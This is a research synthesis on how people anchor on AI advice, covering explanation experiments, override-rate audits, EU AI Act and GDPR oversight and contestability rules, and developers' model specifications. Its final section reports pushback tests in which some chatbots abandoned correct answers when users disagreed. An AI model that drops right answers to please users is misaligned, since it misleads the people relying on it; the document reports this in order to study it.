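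| Support | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Conversation from a menu | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Conversation about the user's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Free conversation with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

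All four types of explanation made people significantly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Only the menu conversation significantly increased switching to right advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group reached the AI's 70% accuracy.

The most flexible conversational interface protected people least against wrong advice, significantly less than the dashboard. He et al. suspect that fluent answers made people think they understood the AI better than they did. Consistent with this, the people who talked to the GPT-4 assistant had the poorest grasp of which features the AI's predictions depended on. They also asked about the AI's reasoning, and a clear explanation of why a model rejected an applicant is not evidence that the rejection was right.

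Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, had more success with a conversation that began with the user's reasons. Their 153 participants predicted whether a university would admit each of four applicants. In the deliberation group, people first rated how much each attribute, such as grades or a recommendation letter, helped or harmed the applicant. The AI then showed its own ratings, and each person discussed the differences with it. People in a comparison group made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and how much each attribute contributed to it, and could then revise their own. A third group worked alone.

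People who deliberated followed 47% of the wrong advice, compared with 65% in the comparison group. They followed 68% of the right advice, compared with 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 59.8% with deliberation and 52.4% in the comparison group. The median weight of advice fell from 0.54 to 0.09, so most people in the deliberation group barely changed their first estimates.

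On these figures, the fall in following wrong advice was six times the fall in following right advice. That is enough to raise accuracy with any AI that is right less than about 86% of the time. But the estimate for right advice is imprecise: the reported spread is compatible with a fall of up to 14 points, which would reduce the ratio to 1.3. The AI was right in half of the cases, and Ma and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for a more accurate AI.

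They also had no group that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. In He and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people give up right answers, so deliberation may partly have avoided a harm that the feature list caused. Accuracy with deliberation was not significantly higher than that of people working alone.

The deliberating AI could revise its rating according to a fixed rule. It moved further towards the user's rating when it was less certain and when GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the user's argument a higher score for qualities such as clarity, evidence and logic. If the AI's uncertainty was 0.4 and the argument scored 0.6, it moved halfway. The AI could therefore also move towards a wrong rating if the user argued for it well. One participant could not tell whether the AI had listened or was "programmed to do so in response to my judgments".

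Deliberation gave people reasons to object. The AI favoured American applicants over Asian ones because of its training data, and 15 of the 48 people who deliberated noticed this bias. But deliberation was slow, taking a median of 236 seconds per decision, compared with 33 in the comparison group. Merely asking for the user's view may not be enough, since requests for human feedback brought no significant gain in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

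### Editing a forecast

People may accept an AI's help more readily if they can change its answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more likely to use a model's forecasts when they could adjust them. Participants' forecasts also became more accurate, which Collins attributes largely to more people choosing the model.

Collins used the published data to check whether the adjustments themselves helped. He looked only at people who had chosen the model and compared their final forecasts with the model's original forecasts. In the "Adjust by 10" group, which could make only small changes to each forecast, the adjustments made no overall difference. In the "Change 10" group, which could change a limited number of forecasts, the adjustments increased the error.

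Both findings can be true. Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 10 points on average and people's own forecasts by 15. If 30% of people use the model when they can't edit it, the average error is 13.5. If 70% use it when they can, and their edits raise its error to 11, the average error is 12.2. The average falls despite the edits because more people use the model, but it would fall further, to 10, if everyone used the model unedited.

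This is a remedy for under-reliance. It doesn't show that editing helps people notice a bad forecast, and a limit on the size of edits would stop them from fully correcting one. Allowing only small changes may even strengthen the anchor, because users can feel they have exercised judgment while staying close to the AI's figure.

### When a correction takes work

Many workers now check data that an AI has already labelled. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how the effort of correcting an error affects this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises their experiment. The researchers showed 2,784 participants ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions supposedly from an AI. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

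Requiring people to supply a correction made them accept more wrong figures, but it also made them reject fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% compared with 66%), but it did not differ once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

The extra work therefore had an effect like general deference to the AI. The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. With an AI that was usually right, the same changes in behaviour would raise accuracy more, because reviewers would have more correct figures to leave unchanged. But they would also miss more of the remaining errors, which matters if their job is to catch rare and serious mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody saves effort by agreeing with the AI.

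People also needed to know enough to challenge the AI's answers. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. In one difficult table, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of people accepted it.

Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. The second result contrasts with Nourani and colleagues' finding that early impressions of a system persist.

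### What a low override rate means

Organisations can easily count how often their staff override an AI. If they do so in only 3% of cases, the advice may be good, or the staff may be accepting almost anything. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 950 are right. Two teams each override 30 of them:

| Team | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Final decisions that are right |
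|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 of 50 | 2 of 950 | 976 |
| B | 2 of 50 | 28 of 950 | 924 |

Both teams override the AI at the same rate, but team A improves on its recommendations and team B makes them worse. To tell the teams apart, the organisation needs to know which recommendations were right, at least for a random sample that includes cases where nobody objected. If it examines only the overrides, it will miss the 48 mistakes that team B accepted.

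When the right answer takes years to emerge, an organisation can plant known errors, as Beck and colleagues did, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, because a team that catches swapped digits may still miss a misapplied rule.

Even team B's record does not prove that the AI's answers anchored its members, because they may not have known the right answers themselves. The organisation can test this by having similar staff judge some of the same cases without AI. If they get 35 of the 50 difficult cases right alone but only two with the AI's answer in view, the AI's answer is changing their decisions. If they get only three right alone, they need training or better information more than a remedy for anchoring. Collins's objection still applies to the first result, because people who believe an AI is highly accurate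 may defer to it for good reason, so the organisation should also ask staff how accurate they think the AI is.

Finally, a low override rate may reflect the effort an override takes. If users must write a justification or get a supervisor's approval, the organisation could drop that requirement for a random half of cases and compare the two halves, counting overrides of right and wrong recommendations separately. These checks concern the people who use the AI, whereas those affected by its decisions may have no override button and depend on a legal right to contest the outcome.

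## What lawmakers and AI developers ask for

When a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, the loan officer may anchor on the AI's recommendation even when it is wrong, and the applicant may never see that recommendation. A right to contest the decision helps the applicant, but it doesn't make the officer less likely to anchor on the AI's recommendation in the next case. It also does little for the applicant if the reviewer starts from the same recommendation.

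The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, such as the bank, who use them. It bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older law on personal data, protects people from some fully automated decisions.

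### Rules for the person using the AI

Article 13 of the AI Act (reprinted in RGPD's *Article 13*) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also come with clear and complete instructions that include the accuracy to expect. A bank could use that figure to work out the break-even ratio for any remedy it is considering, but an average for the whole system doesn't help a loan officer tell which recommendations are wrong.

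Article 14 deals with human oversight. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
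- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Awareness of it will do little if it works like the warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, which did not significantly reduce a biased writing assistant's influence. The power to override is essential, but an officer who sees nothing wrong with a recommendation has no reason to use it. Tools for interpreting the output may help if they make mistakes easy to see, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments. But many explanations mainly make people agree more with the AI.

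Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider could therefore have officers record their own judgment first, or could plant test errors to find out how many they catch. The article doesn't specifically require either.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that its awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The provider can put a warning in the manual, but a bank using the system decides how many applications an officer must handle in a day and whether an override needs a manager's approval. An inspector can easily check that the warning exists, but would need test cases with known answers to find out whether it works.

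The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Suppose one reviewer confirms 95% of right matches and 60% of wrong ones. If a second reviewer is equally good and their mistakes are independent, both confirm 90.25% of right matches (0.95 × 0.95) and 36% of wrong ones (0.60 × 0.60). The second check reduces confirmations of wrong matches by 24 percentage points and of right matches by 4.75, so it raises accuracy as long as fewer than about 83% of the matches are right. If acting on a wrong match does three times as much harm as missing a right one, the check is worthwhile as long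 as fewer than about 94% are right. But both reviewers know whom the system picked out. If that anchors them in the same way, they will tend to confirm the same wrong matches, and the second check will help much less.

### Which rules apply now

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Articles 13 and 14. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time.

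| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest certain fully automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, among other duties | Since 2 August 2026 |
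| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for people affected by certain decisions | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information for deployers and human oversight | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems |

The two duties in the AI Act that already apply to a wide range of systems do little to reduce anchoring. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The new version requires them to support its development, but explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The European Commission explains that Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with an AI. This can keep someone from mistaking a chatbot for a human adviser, but it doesn't help them decide whether its answer is right.

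Some high-risk systems may remain exempt even after 2027. The Act exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. For example, if the first copy of a hiring tool goes on sale in November 2027, the provider can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists the same deadline.

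### Rights for the person affected

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on an Annex III system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems or cases where other EU law already provides it.

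It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article is not in the postponed sections, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Anchoring also makes the AI's role hard to describe. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* includes a recital (a passage explaining a law's purpose) that refers to decisions based "mainly" on an AI's output, but the article of the law itself has no such qualification. Most people in the writing-assistant experiments denied that the AI had influenced them. Similarly, a loan officer who reads an AI's recommendation, looks through the file and refuses the loan may sincerely believe that the decision was mainly her own. The bank could then give an honest explanation that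 understates the AI's role. A record of her judgment before she saw the recommendation would be better evidence of that role.

Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation but not to a new decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot detect errors or challenge unfair outcomes without knowing how a decision was made. BEUC wants EU guidelines to link explanations to enforcement and redress.

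Where Article 22 of the GDPR permits a significant decision based solely on automated processing, the person affected can generally demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve every recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice limited that possibility in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An applicant can therefore have a right to contest a score that a lender relies on heavily, whether or not that reliance is excessive.

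### What a challenge needs

Contestability is the practical ability to dispute a decision and have it reconsidered. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it more narrowly as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require only that the information show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, which is a much lower standard than proving that the decision should be overturned.

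Companies often prefer counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". This may help an applicant succeed next time, but it doesn't show whether the refusal was a mistake. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing her the bank's data and asking whether they are correct would be simpler and more reliable.

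Discrimination is harder to detect. A model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority who would have got an interview if she had been a white man, even though changing only her sex or only her ethnicity would have made no difference. Ruling out such cases requires testing every combination of characteristics that the model should not use. With one alternative for each characteristic, there are seven combinations to test for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. A company that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can also pick one that makes its decision look reasonable.

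The person may also have relevant information that the model lacks. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Even if the model is 95% accurate, he has good reason to think that its prediction is wrong in his case. To argue this, he must learn that his diet influenced the prediction and know enough medicine to see why that reasoning doesn't apply to him.

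Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who understands the system and the law. There would have to be a limit on the number of questions, because the answers can reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model. Case workers would also be expensive.

They leave aside decisions in which a human has the final say, where anchoring matters most. Someone challenging such a decision also needs to know how the human used the AI's advice, since a person can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. But a challenge can also weaken an anchor. Yaojun's diagnosis gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the prediction, much as the counter-arguments did for the German car experts.

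### A credible second look

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a review needs a simple way for people to file a challenge, an impartial reviewer, and short, published deadlines. Silence from the organisation should not count as a refusal. The reviewer needs access to the full record, including information about the model where the reasons for the decision depend on it. The organisation must respond to substantial points, correct wrong decisions, and publish the outcomes of appeals. Abiri warns that without real access and remedies, the review would be only for show.

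His aim is legitimacy, meaning that people accept the AI-backed decision as a rightful use of power. Legitimacy differs from accuracy, because people may accept a wrong decision if the review was polite and prompt. Access to the full record could even anchor the reviewer on both the AI's recommendation and the first officer's decision. It would be better for the reviewer to judge the case from the underlying facts and the applicant's objections, write down a conclusion, and only then open the rest of the record. This applies the answer-first design to appeals and has the same drawback, which is that the reviewer may stick to a poor first judgment.

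Reviewing only contested decisions can make this worthwhile. Suppose a bank refuses 400 loans, 350 rightly and 50 wrongly. If people contest 35 of the right refusals and 20 of the wrong ones, about 64% of contested refusals are right, compared with 87.5% of all refusals. The break-even ratio falls from 7 to 1.75.

| Refusals reviewed | Wrong refusals overturned | Right refusals overturned | Change in right decisions |
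|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, fresh reviewer | 35 of 50 | 70 of 350 | −35 |
| 55 contested, fresh reviewer | 14 of 20 | 7 of 35 | +7 |
| 55 contested, anchored reviewer | 2 of 20 | 1 of 35 | +1 |

The fresh reviewer overturns 70% of wrong refusals and 20% of right ones. Reviewing all refusals this way does harm, but reviewing only the contested ones helps. That benefit depends on wrongly refused applicants being more likely to complain than rightly refused ones. Some wrongly refused applicants will not know they have grounds to complain, and nobody is likely to contest a loan they should not have received.

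### What AI developers tell their models

Asking a chatbot whether a used car is worth 5,200 euros mostly falls outside the high-risk rules. The answer depends more on how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI describes this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude, which it published in its current form in January 2026.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec ask models to describe significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support. Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives on contested questions, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Both approaches should limit the false balance that comes from arguing equally well for every answer. But users still get a single answer to most factual questions, so they can still anchor on it.

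The Model Spec ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome and a confident wrong answer as the worst, with hedging or not answering in between. The constitution asks Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has. These are sensible aims, but they help users only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

The constitution also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, while accepting forms of reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer who wants working code may not want a lesson in writing it. A chatbot could support independent judgment by asking for the car buyer's estimate before giving its own. Neither document makes this the default, and many users would find it annoying.

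Both companies also tell their models not to agree with users merely to please them. In Saadat and Nemzer's pushback tests, GPT-5.2 gave up many right answers even though the Model Spec already contained this rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did too, but Anthropic released that model before it published the constitution. The later Sonnet 4.6 did better in Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test.

Those tests measured the models' answers, and a model that keeps its correct answers under pressure may still leave users anchored on its wrong ones. To test the promise to support independent thinking, a company would have to give people the same questions with and without the behaviour it recommends, then compare how often they follow correct and incorrect advice.
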